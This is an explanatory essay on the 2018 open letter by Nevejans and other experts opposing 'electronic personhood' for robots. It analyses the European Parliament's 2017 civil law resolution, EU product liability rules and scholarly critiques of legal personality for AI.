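# The April 2018 open letter to the European Commission against electronic personhood for robots

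## What the European Parliament proposed and how the letter came about

In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries published an open letter to the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. They asked the Commission not to create a new legal status of "electronic person" for robots. The signatories worked in artificial intelligence, robotics, law, medicine and ethics. Nathalie Nevejans, who teaches law at the University of Artois in France, wrote the letter in response to a resolution that the European Parliament had adopted in February 2017, particularly sub-paragraph 59(f).

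The dispute is about who should pay compensation when a robot that learns from experience injures someone in a way nobody foresaw. Members of Parliament wanted the Commission to consider whether the robot itself might one day owe the money.

### Legal personality

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, for example to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every human being has it, and lawyers call a human holder a natural person. Companies and associations have it because legislators gave it to them; the letter's term for a non-human holder is "legal entity". If a delivery company's van hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company, and any compensation comes from the company's own assets, whoever owns its shares.

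The word "person" makes the idea sound stranger than it is. Maastricht University's *Should robots be given legal personhood?* describes an event where many of the non-lawyers took legal personhood to mean likeness to a human being, which worried them. Some became more open to the idea after the lawyers explained that a legislator can confer the status "on anybody or anything" and that companies have long had it, but they still wanted to know which problem it would solve.

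Legal personality does not come with a fixed set of rights. A company can own a building and go to court, but it cannot vote or marry. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) likens the electronic person to a company because it would have specific rights and responsibilities but not human rights. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a chapter on how the concept of legal personality might evolve, argues that most legal systems could already confer it on AI, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. Legislators therefore decide whether to grant the status and which rights and duties would go with it. Parliament's own list of rights and duties changed between 2016 and 2017.

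### The resolution of 16 February 2017

The European Parliament's resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is a request and has no legal force. In the EU, the Commission proposes legislation, but Parliament can ask it for a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In paragraph 65, Parliament asked for a directive (an EU law that member states then write into their own law) on civil law rules for robotics. The Commission can refuse such a request but must state its reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) noted on the day of the vote.

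Most of the 68 paragraphs have nothing to do with personhood. They deal with drones, care robots, surgical training, jobs, data protection and a possible European agency for robotics. Liability takes up paragraphs 49 to 59. In paragraph 56 Parliament set out a principle for sharing responsibility among the people behind a robot, and added that at least for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". In paragraph 59 it turned to the future. When the Commission assessed the likely impact of its new law, Parliament wanted it to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions", and named six:

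- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, much as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than pay for damage where insurance does not;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a compensation fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee and periodic payments;
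- (e) a registration number in an EU register, so that anyone who deals with a robot can look up its fund, the limits of that fund's liability for property damage and the names of the contributors;
- (f) "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which the most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, would count as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Electronic personality would "possibly" apply where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal with third parties independently.

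The first five options form a single scheme of insurance, funds and a register. The sixth, electronic personhood, is different in kind, and Parliament listed it last, as the most distant prospect. The annex, where Parliament listed what it wanted the directive to contain, recommends compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but does not mention electronic persons. Parliament thus asked the Commission to study the idea but did not ask it to propose a law enacting it.

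It is also unclear whether the EU could have passed such a law. Parliament named Article 114 of the same treaty as the basis for the directive. That article allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) reports that Sybe de Vries asked at a Utrecht University seminar in May 2018 whether the EU has the power to grant robots legal personality at all. Article 114 might one day provide the basis, but it would be hard to create a wholly new EU regime in civil law, which belongs largely to the member states.

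Accounts of the vote differ. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* and the press release that the European Parliament (2017) issued that afternoon both give 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary on Parliament's website, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Parltrack, a site that follows parliamentary procedures, lists more than two dozen roll-call votes on the report, so one of the two counts may be from a vote other than the final one. The figures from the day of the vote look safer, though the majority was large on either count.

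Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg Social Democrat who had steered the text through Parliament as rapporteur, was unhappy with the vote because a majority had removed passages on robots and employment, including one on a general basic income. According to Insurance Journal (2017), she told reporters that her colleagues had refused to consider possible harm to the job market. Electronic personhood was not the source of her disappointment, and she had tried to ease concerns about it in the debate the day before. Her first point, as Kalogeraki (2017) records in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, was that nobody was proposing to put robots on a par with people.

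### The draft of 2016 and Nevejans's study

The idea had looked bolder in the first draft, nine months earlier. Parliament's legal affairs committee had set up a working group on robotics in 2015, and Delvaux (2016) presented the draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 31 May 2016. In its recitals (the lettered reasons that precede the numbered requests), she wrote that it was increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status, and asked whether they were natural persons, legal persons, animals, objects or something new. Fortune (2016) reported that June that the German engineering association VDMA, which represents companies such as Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, found the proposals too complicated and too early.

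The draft and the adopted text differ on several points that matter for the letter:

| Point | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Time frame for the status | None | "in the long run" |
| What an electronic person has | "specific rights and obligations", including the duty to make good damage | The duty to make good damage |
| Robots that decide or deal with others independently | Electronic personality applies | Electronic personality "possibly" applies |
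| Compensation fund | Could also take in payments made to robots for their services | No mention of such payments |
| Effect of a robot's greater autonomy | Less responsibility for the other parties | More responsibility for the robot's trainer |
| Who is responsible for now | No statement | A human |

In the fifth row, the adopted text reverses the draft by making the trainer's responsibility grow as machines become more capable. Under the draft, human responsibility would have shrunk, leaving an obvious gap for an electronic person to fill.

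The legal affairs committee commissioned Nevejans, who later wrote the letter, to assess the draft from a legal and ethical point of view. She finished her study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), in October 2016, between the two versions. She commended the attempt to write liability rules for autonomous robots, and thought insurance, perhaps together with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively than personhood. But she rejected the electronic person outright, calling the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She argued that a company can act in law only because humans act for it, and that a machine with rights would make no sense and might ruin the market for robots. She also traced the proposal to a "fanciful vision of the robot" from novels and films.

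The committee still kept the electronic person. Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which the committee sent to the full Parliament on 27 January, has paragraph 59(f) word for word as Parliament then adopted it. (Parliament did delete a seventh option, on collective claims by consumers.) But the committee had cut the "rights and obligations", the robots' payments for their services, which Nevejans had singled out as absurd, and a passage about robots that might become self-aware, which she had also criticised. These cuts all went in the direction she had advised, though not as far as removing the electronic person. Nobody can credit them to her alone, because the committee also had hundreds of amendments from its own members and other committees.

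*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) dates the prominence of the robot rights debate to the draft and quotes its phrase "specific rights and obligations", which Parliament had dropped three years earlier.

### The letter

Nevejans returned to the subject because, in early 2018, Commission officials were drafting a first communication on AI and robotics, a policy paper that sets out what the Commission intends to do. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, her call to colleagues for signatures, Nevejans (2018) warned that the communication "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots". She said she had written an open letter "on the model of Elon Musk's" to oppose this. She did not say which of the open letters associated with Musk she meant, but a likely candidate is the 2017 letter in which he and other industry leaders warned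 a United Nations conference about autonomous weapons.

She wrote the letter in March, according to RENFORCE Blog. It is dated 5 April 2018 and addressed to the Commission, including its president, Jean-Claude Juncker. The Commission published its AI strategy 20 days later, on 25 April.

The short letter opens with a preamble in which the signatories welcome European rules for robotics and AI and ask lawmakers to consider the "societal, psychological and ethical impacts" (in the English wording quoted by Euronews (2018)) as well as the economic and legal ones. It then makes two numbered claims. The first is that legislators should act without haste or bias, and that "the benefit to all humanity should preside over the framework", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Giving robots legal status breaches human rights, experts warn EU* (2018). The second makes the main argument. The signatories write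 that supporters of an electronic person justify it by claiming that nobody could prove liability for damage by autonomous robots, and that this claim is false. They accuse these supporters of overrating what robots can do, and then reject three existing models for the new status: the natural person, the legal entity and the trust, an arrangement in which a trustee manages assets for a purpose or for someone else's benefit. The letter ends by asking the EU to put the protection of users and third parties at the heart of its rules, and to create what TechSPARK quotes as an "actionable framework" for innovative and reliable AI and robotics.

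Nevejans and her co-signatories therefore wanted regulation, and said so first. They were less careful with Parliament's resolution, quoting only paragraph 59(f) and calling it a recommendation to the Commission. They leave out the other five options, the words "explore, analyse and consider", and the statement in paragraph 56 that a human must bear responsibility for now. The French wording may have made the proposal seem stronger. In the French text in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the quoted paragraph translates into English as "a legal personality specific to robots", while the English resolution has only "a specific legal status".

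### The signatories

Reports on the letter give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing it. Nevejans had more than 100 names when she sent out her call. Delcker's Politico story of 11 April, *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (2018), counted 156 from 14 countries, and most later coverage repeats that figure. By 13 April there were 162, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. UP' Magazine put the number at 220, and RENFORCE Blog at 257 as of 8 June. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives a total of 285.

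The letter's website listed all the signatories. Anyone in a relevant field could apply to sign, and a moderator approved the entries. Because only people who agreed with the letter signed it, the number of signatures doesn't show what the field as a whole thought.

The signatories came from a wider range of fields than the "AI experts" newspapers often wrote of. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* mentions industry leaders, health specialists, political leaders and experts in law and ethics alongside the researchers, and goTech Awards' *Calls to halt ‘electronic personhood’ for robots* (2018) mentions chief executives. Some of the best-known signatories came from robotics. Gizmodo highlighted Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics from the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the Robotics and Automation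 Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. Organisations could also sign, and the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis did so through its president, Elpida Vamvaka.

Two signatories gave different reasons for signing. Sanja Dogramadzi, who works on medical robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, told TechSPARK that the creators of AI "are solely responsible for its actions" and that she wanted governing principles for AI instead of a legal status. The RENFORCE Blog writer signed after the Utrecht seminar for a narrower reason, believing that Parliament should have drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously and after much more thorough study of robotics.

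## The argument that someone can already be held liable

The letter mainly argues that Parliament was wrong to think that liability for damage caused by "autonomous", "unpredictable" and "self-learning" robots is "impossible to prove" (quoted from the text in UP' Magazine). If the signatories are right, the problem that electronic personhood is meant to solve does not exist.

The signatories then explain how Parliament came to be wrong. In the English wording quoted by The Irish Times, they blame an "overvaluation" of what even the best robots could do, a "superficial understanding" of how robots learn and why they are hard to predict, and an image of robots distorted by science fiction and sensational press announcements. This may explain why somebody would believe the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The signatories cite no law under which an injured person could sue,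 and they don't work through an example of an accident. Delcker reported that they considered the EU's existing civil law sufficient, but the letter doesn't say this, and it opens with a call for European rules.

### What Parliament wrote about liability

The European Parliament argued in recitals AB to AI of its resolution that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool in someone's hands, so lawmakers must ask whether the ordinary rules are enough (AB) and whether robots need a legal category of their own (AC). It noted that robots themselves cannot be liable under current law. Existing rules cover harm that a particular person could have foreseen and avoided, and manufacturers, operators, owners or users may also face strict liability, which requires proof of damage and causation but not of fault (AD, AE). But in Parliament's view, once a robot takes autonomous decisions,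 the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible for providing compensation" (AF). It saw a similar problem in contract law with machines that negotiate and conclude contracts (AG). It added that product liability "may not be sufficient", because the injured person has to prove the defect and its link to the damage (AH), and that current law as a whole "would not be sufficient" for robots that learn from their own experience in unforeseeable ways (AI).

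The signatories' paraphrase is fair to the flat statements in AF and AI, but it is too strong for AB, which raises a question, and for AH, which uses "may". It also leaves out Parliament's acceptance that existing rules already apply to robots, and it confuses two problems. Sometimes a victim knows that the manufacturer would be liable for a defect but can't prove that there was one. In other cases everyone agrees on what happened, but no rule makes anybody pay. "Impossible to prove" describes the lack of evidence, while AF is mainly about the missing rule. Courts and legislators can deal with a lack of evidence by easing the burden of proof, but a missing rule requires a new one that names somebody who must pay.

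Parliament also described product liability too narrowly. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the law in force, makes producers pay for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. According to recital AH, the directive could cover only manufacturing defects. But under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, whatever the cause. Nevejans had explained in her 2016 study that poor warnings or deficient safety systems could count as defects, and that some damage from robots' new abilities might be covered too.

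In that study she was more cautious than in the letter. She granted that it "may be more difficult to ascertain what caused the damage", particularly if a robot learns by itself, and that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking. She proposed settling in advance who pays: the designer or producer for errors in design or production, the programmer of a harmful application for a robot with open-source software, and the user or owner for damage during use or learning. In one of her harder cases, a series of shops hire the same robot, and each may teach it something. If nobody can tell which shop taught it the harmful behaviour, she would make the company that hires it out liable. This default rule supports the letter's claim better than anything in the letter does, because it gives the victim someone to claim from without having to reconstruct what the robot learned. The insurance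 and fund that she preferred to personhood would supplement such rules.

### Unpredictable robots and unpredictable cats

Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert at Harvard who had no part in the letter, told Gizmodo that she did not understand why people treated unpredictable behaviour as a new and unsolvable problem. She said that "your cat makes autonomous decisions, too", but that nobody holds the cat legally responsible.

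European law supports her argument. The Commission later set up a group of independent experts, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), noted that legislators had long made it easier to claim for damage by animals. Some countries make the keeper liable regardless of fault, and others presume the keeper was at fault.

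More people may be responsible for what a robot does than for what a cat does. If a driverless car hits a tree, as in one of the Expert Group's examples, the cause may be a poor design, wrong data from outside, a faulty update or an owner's failure to install an update. The victim's difficulty is then that too many parties might be liable. When it is unclear which possible cause was decisive, most European legal systems hold all the parties liable together. The others hold nobody liable, which is the result that Parliament feared.

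The comparison also separates the letter's claim about liability from its claim about what robots can do. The claim about abilities was reasonable in 2018, when Delcker wrote that the best systems could play Go or recognise images and do essentially nothing else. It is now out of date. Companies sell general-purpose agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and it is easy to imagine one doing something its maker did not foresee. The claim about liability doesn't depend on what robots can do, because legislators can make the producer or user of a very capable robot liable as easily as the producer or user of a crude one.

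### Who would still have a reason to make robots safe

Nevejans and Noel Sharkey also made an argument to the press that is not in the letter. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Nevejans told Delcker. Sharkey called the proposal "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". He later told Raconteur that it makes no sense to hold computer code responsible for its outputs when it has no understanding of what it has done.

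The argument is that a manufacturer that pays for injuries has a financial reason to prevent them, and that this reason weakens if the robot's fund pays and the manufacturer owes only its contribution to the fund. Sharkey's suspicion about manufacturers' motives is harder to support. Delcker did count some manufacturers among the supporters, but the German engineering association VDMA had objected to the 2016 draft.

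In paragraph 59(f), Parliament wrote that electronic persons would be responsible for making good the damage they cause, but it did not say whether manufacturers would remain liable too. The option to limit manufacturers' liability if they pay into a fund or insure jointly is in paragraph 59(c), which the letter does not quote. The incentive objection therefore applies to 59(c) even if no robot ever becomes a person. According to the Expert Group, legislators often couple strict liability with a cap, partly to make the risk insurable. Parliament also said in paragraph 52 that, except for property damage, the new law should "in no way restrict" what a victim can recover merely because a non-human caused the harm.

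Mady Delvaux replied to the critics in a Leaders League interview of 19 April 2018, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*. She credited the idea behind the electronic person to Andrea Bertolini, a professor at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, and Alain Bensoussan, a technology lawyer in Paris. As she described it, if a robot injured somebody and the robot's autonomy meant that no one was liable, the victim could draw, as a last resort, on a fund raised through the robot's electronic personality. She also reported, without rebutting it, the objection of consumer associations and experts that companies might escape accountability and "be tempted to take bigger risks".

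### A worked example

Much depends on whether an electronic person's liability would replace other people's liability or add to it. In an invented example, a care home uses a robot that learns how to lift residents. After some months it has learned a faster lift, and it drops a resident. Damages for the injury come to €400,000, but the robot's fund holds only €100,000.

The resident can sue the manufacturer under the 1985 directive. She does not have to show that anyone was careless, but she must prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. She would argue that people are entitled to expect a care robot not to learn a dangerous lift. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the robot into circulation, or that scientific knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover it. Because the robot learned the lift in the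 care home, the manufacturer could argue both defences. If they fail, it owes her full compensation, which no contract term can reduce.

Under ordinary fault rules, she has to show that someone was careless, such as care home staff who ignored a warning or a manufacturer that skipped a test. If everyone took proper care, she can't recover anything under these rules. The 1985 directive leaves such claims intact, so she can also claim under the directive.

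| Rule | What the resident receives | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive | €400,000 if her claim succeeds, otherwise nothing | The manufacturer |
| Fault rules | €400,000 if she proves carelessness, otherwise nothing | Whoever was careless |
| Electronic person replaces other liability | €100,000 once she shows that the robot injured her | The robot's fund |
| Electronic person adds to other liability | €400,000 if she has a good claim against someone else, otherwise €100,000 | The liable party, or the fund if there is none |

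If the electronic person replaces other liability, the resident is €300,000 short even when the manufacturer was plainly negligent, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52. She would still receive more on average than under the existing rules if her chance of winning in court were below one in four, so the case for replacement depends on proof being very difficult. Replacement would also give the manufacturer less reason to spend on safety. A design change that costs €200,000 for each such accident it prevents saves money for a manufacturer that expects to pay €400,000, but not for one whose loss stops at €100,000. Nevejans and Sharkey's objection is sound against this version.

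The argument is much weaker if the electronic person only adds to other liability. The resident can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, and she is never worse off than before. But her benefit comes from the €100,000, and legislators can create a fund without making the robot a person. Parliament's own options (b) to (e) describe such a fund.

### What the EU's experts and legislators did next

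The Expert Group considered electronic personhood and cited the open letter as a sign of how controversial the idea had been. Its 16 members concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. Even when fully autonomous technology causes harm, they wrote, the risk is generally attributable to existing people or companies, and where it is not, new laws directed at individuals are a better response than a new kind of person. They gave the example of a driverless car that is itself liable. Somebody has to provide the car with assets or pay its insurance premiums. The car's personality is a formality if that money is enough to compensate victims. If it falls short, they will pursue whoever benefits from the car, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil".

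The experts were closer to Parliament on the difficulty of proof. They found that existing law gave victims at least basic protection but could leave some with little or no compensation. In one of their examples, a smoke detector fails to sound. Faulty wiring may be visible, but finding an error in the built-in software takes careful analysis. An algorithm that has changed through machine learning is even harder to examine, and the cost may deter a victim from suing.

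To make proof easier, the group recommended that producers equip machines to record what they do, where appropriate, and that a missing record count against the defendant. It also recommended that a care home using a robot in place of a nurse be liable for the robot as it would be for the nurse. The experts doubted that insurance would be enough, since it cannot replace clear liability rules and insurers may refuse to cover a technology with no claims history. Bertolini and Episcopo later criticised the report for covering too wide a range of technologies and for a distinction between high and low risk that could create legal uncertainty.

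EU legislators adopted some of these ideas in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new rules originally applied only "after 9 December", so neither directive covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by moving the start date one day earlier.

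The injured resident would have a much better case under the 2024 directive:

- Software counts as a product, and a court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety.
- If her claim is plausible, the manufacturer has to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough for her to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.
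- The manufacturer cannot plead that the defect arose later if it lies in software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates has control.

The manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Expert Group wanted to abolish this defence, and member states can exclude it in some circumstances. National law cannot cap what the manufacturer owes the victim, so the directive rules out the kind of bargain Parliament suggested in 59(c). If no one is liable, or the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. EU law therefore allows the kind of fund Delvaux described without electronic personhood.

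Fault rules have had no such reform. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Each country's law still governs these claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of Parliament were split over bringing such rules back.

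The largest remaining gap is purely financial loss, which the 2024 directive does not cover. It covers only death, injury and damage to property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will therefore be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan leaves such losses with the client. The Expert Group had warned in 2019 that losses from self-learning algorithms on financial markets would often go uncompensated. Parliament's concern in recital AG about machines that make contracts remains the most relevant of its concerns. Even here, though, the bank and the client are both identifiable. The client bears the loss under the contract, and legislators could change that without creating an electronic person.

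## The argument that no existing legal model fits a robot

After disputing Parliament's view of liability, the signatories turn to the law of persons. In UP' Magazine's translation, they call a legal personality for robots inappropriate "whatever the legal status envisaged". They consider the natural person, the legal entity and the trust as models, and reject each in a few sentences. Much of the reasoning comes from Nevejans's 2016 study, which contains a fuller version.

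### The natural person

In sub-argument (a), the signatories argue that if legislators modelled a robot's legal status on that of a human being, the robot would hold human rights, including the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship. They say that granting a robot these rights would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

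In her 2016 study, Nevejans asked which rights a robot would get, and gave as possible examples life (not being destroyed), dignity, equality with humans, retirement and pay. She imagined a robot that refuses to cross a dangerous zone, a farm robot that demands leave, and a care robot that wants a salary before it looks after an elderly person. Nobody would have a reason to buy such machines. Citizenship was not among her examples, and the signatories may have added it because Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen in October 2017. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo (2018) compares that decision to Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator.

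The first step is true if "modelled on" means copied in full, but the second doesn't follow, because a treaty that guarantees rights to humans does not forbid legislators to give similar rights to something else. The Convention's first protocol protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", so companies already hold one of the Convention's rights. The Convention also contains no right to pay or to citizenship, so giving a robot either one would not seem to contradict it.

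James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that the argument was "circular and nonsensical", since it amounts to saying that human rights for robots would violate human rights. He said the signatories might mean that existing law reserves these rights for humans, which is often true, but that such law may be as unethical as the racist laws of the past. Or they might mean that robots' rights could conflict with people's rights, which he said is true of all rights.

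Hughes's second answer is too hasty. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Gizmodo that legislators should be very careful about extending voting rights to robots, because manufacturers can mass-produce them. A company that made a million voting robots could outvote a city. That outcome would truly conflict with the rights of human beings, and the risk of it is a better argument than the one in the letter.

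Hughes agreed with the signatories that the robots of 2018 had no moral standing, but objected that they had excluded robots permanently. Baum thought that machines might one day merit personhood, probably in a different form from ours, and wanted to debate the question immediately but make final decisions later. Michael LaBossiere, a philosopher at Florida A&M University, said that no existing robot remotely qualified, but that legislators should prepare for the possibility. He would presume that an artificial being qualifies if it passes the same language and behavioural tests as a human. Language models have since made the language tests much easier to pass, but whether these models have any interests to protect is still unsettled, so language now looks like a weak test on its own.

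This has little bearing on paragraph 59(f), because Parliament did not propose the natural person as a model. The legal affairs committee had already cut the words "specific rights and obligations", which left only a duty to pay for damage. Pagallo (2018), who discusses the letter in *Apples, oranges, robots*, does find it unclear whether Parliament meant full personhood or only accountability in contract and business law. But legislators can grant personality one right at a time. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, give the example of the unborn child, who may have inheritance rights without yet being a natural person.

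The signatories could answer that something tends to gain more rights once the law calls it a person. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, recalls that in 2014 the US Supreme Court let the company Hobby Lobby invoke religious freedom to avoid paying for certain contraceptives in its employees' health plan. The risk is probably smaller in Europe, where, according to Pagallo, most companies have no political rights such as freedom of speech.

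Nevejans also worried about the word "person" itself. She thought a new type of person would blur the line between the living and the inert, and eventually reduce people to the rank of machines. That is speculative, but a more modest version has some support. Avila Negri cites the observation that the more human a robot looks, the more people blame the robot rather than its user. If the label "electronic person" had the same effect, it would draw attention away from the people responsible, even if the status carried no rights.

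### The legal entity

In (b) the signatories argue that a company can be a legal person only because human beings represent and direct it, and that nobody does this for a robot. In her study, Nevejans had called a company without humans a "mere empty shell" and asked who would be behind an electronic person. If a human represented the robot, she argued, its personality would be a fiction like a company's, and legislators would have built a sophisticated mechanism for a pointless result. If no human did, the robot itself would have to act in law, and she could not see how "a carcass devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will" might do that. She thought that the 2016 draft was meant to remove the human, and that this was not foreseeable within the 10 to 15 years the draft covered.

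The letter addresses only the half of the dilemma in which there is no human behind the robot. This is hard to reconcile with the signatories' main argument, which assumes that a person or company can answer for what a robot does. They could reply that an owner uses a robot and profits from it but does not speak for it the way a director speaks for a company. But directors speak for companies because company law requires companies to have them. Legislators could also require every electronic person to have a human representative.

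Supporters of the proposal had something like corporate personhood in mind. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that making manufacturers or owners liable would no longer work once robots were fully autonomous, and that the EU should give robots a personality "like companies have". This "doesn't mean the robot is self-conscious, or can marry another robot," she said. Delcker traces the idea to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV granted personhood to monasteries. Mady Delvaux told him that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it.

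Delvaux's answer does not address the charge that such a status would be pointless. That charge fails as a general principle, since companies also have humans behind them and are still useful. A company keeps its assets separate from its owners' and gives customers and creditors a single party to deal with and sue. Whether an electronic person would be similarly useful depends on what legislators want from it. Bertolini and Episcopo, like the Expert Group, think it would change little for compensation, because somebody else has to supply the capital of a robot that earns nothing. Personality would mainly cap what whoever supplies the capital owes, and legislators could do that with insurance or a simple limit on damages. If the robot does charge for its work, the fee is in effect a tax on its users. Nevejans was largely right about compensation.

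The claim that a legal entity needs humans behind it is less secure. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, had challenged it before the letter appeared. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, observes that a legally binding agreement can give effect to an algorithm's output. His technique uses the limited liability company (LLC), a very flexible American form of business. Roughly, a founder sets up an LLC, writes into its operating agreement that it will do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, describes the result as a company that owns the program and permanently has no members. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, concludes that this allows software to enter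 contracts, own property, sue and be sued, or come very close to it.

Häusermann limits this argument to certain US states, and it is controversial even there. Some critics expect courts to find a way to stop such companies, because the companies are too far outside legal experience, because judges would fear a robot takeover, or because law exists to promote human rights. Bayern (2019) rejects these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*. He and five co-authors also encouraged lawyers elsewhere to look for similar openings in their own national laws. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues write that a system may "inhabit" a company, but take no position on whether it should.

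If Bayern is right, a legal entity can exist with nobody behind it, but that doesn't make it a good idea. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant described two dangers in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), which Pagallo discusses at length. People might use a robot with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. The robot might also violate people's rights with impunity, because nobody can make it pay once its account is empty, and a prison sentence would have no effect on it. A company with no members, run by a program, would carry both risks. These risks are better reasons for insisting on a human than the signatories' claim that the legal model requires one.

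Avila Negri attacks the comparison with companies from the other side. The signatories reject it because robots are too unlike companies. He thinks that supporters overlook how badly the company model already works:

- Lawyers treat very different organisations as one kind of thing because they share the label "legal person". An electronic person would do the same to surgical robots, military drones and companions for the elderly, which raise different problems.
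- Limited liability moves risk onto outsiders. A bank can negotiate better terms with a risky company, but people living near its mine cannot. People who share a street or a ward with robots would be in the position of the mine's neighbours.
- Lawmakers have had to look past the single company to whoever controls a multinational group. A separate person for each robot would again hide the people in control.

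He also agrees that a fund for victims does not require an electronic person. His criticism is a stronger objection to Lucchetti's proposal than the letter is, because it applies even if every robot has a human representative.

### The trust

The third model the signatories reject is the trust, which has relatives in the French *fiducie* and the German *Treuhand*. In point (c), they object that a trust is extremely complex, requires very specialised skills and would not resolve liability. They add that it would still need a human trustee, as a last resort, to manage the robot.

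The manufacturer of a care robot could put €100,000 in trust, and a trustee could invest the money and use it to compensate residents the robot injures. The complexity of this arrangement is a matter of cost. The trustee's fees would make no sense for a robot vacuum cleaner, but might be trivial for a fleet of driverless cars. The objection that a trust would not settle liability is sound. A trust determines who manages the money and for what purpose, but legislators would still have to decide when a resident can claim it and whether the manufacturer owes her any damages the trust can't cover. They would have to decide the same things if a company held the money, or if it were held in any other way.

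The objection to a human trustee is odd. In (b) the signatories reject the company model because a robot has no human behind it, but in (c) they reject the trust because it would put a human behind the robot. These positions are consistent only if, as in Nevejans's dilemma, a status with a human behind it is pointless, and the letter omits that step. The trust is also a strange model for legal personality, because in English law a trust is not a person and the trustee owns the assets. A trust would therefore give victims a fund without making the robot a person, which is close to what Nevejans had recommended in 2016.

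### Options outside the letter's list

Even if all three sub-arguments were sound, the signatories' conclusion would follow only if a robot's legal status had to copy one of the three models. They give no reason to think it must. Parliament had asked about a "specific" legal status, which suggests a status made for robots.

Pagallo calls the letter's list of models "incomplete" and adds registers of artificial agents, insurance policies and a modern version of the Roman *peculium*. The *peculium* was money or property that the head of a household gave to a slave or a son to do business with. Roman law treated slaves as things, yet they played a crucial part in trade. The arrangement protected both masters, who could otherwise be ruined by a slave's bad decisions, and the people who dealt with the slave. Pagallo suggests a digital *peculium* for shared driverless cars, as a counterpart to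 the public funds that many countries keep for victims of road accidents.

However, a register, an insurance policy or a *peculium* does not make a robot a person, so these examples don't refute the signatories' conclusion about personality. If anything, they support it by showing how much legislators can do without granting personality. Pagallo disputes a broader conclusion, that robots should have no legal role except as tools. He distinguishes legal persons, who have rights and duties of their own, from agents, whose acts can create rights and obligations, often for somebody else. The European Union acted for almost two decades before it had legal personality. A robot may therefore be fit to conclude a contract for its owner even if it should not be a legal person. Pagallo's position on personhood is close to the signatories'. He would drop full personhood for the medium term and try out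 new forms of accountability in special test zones, like those Japan has used for robots since 2003.

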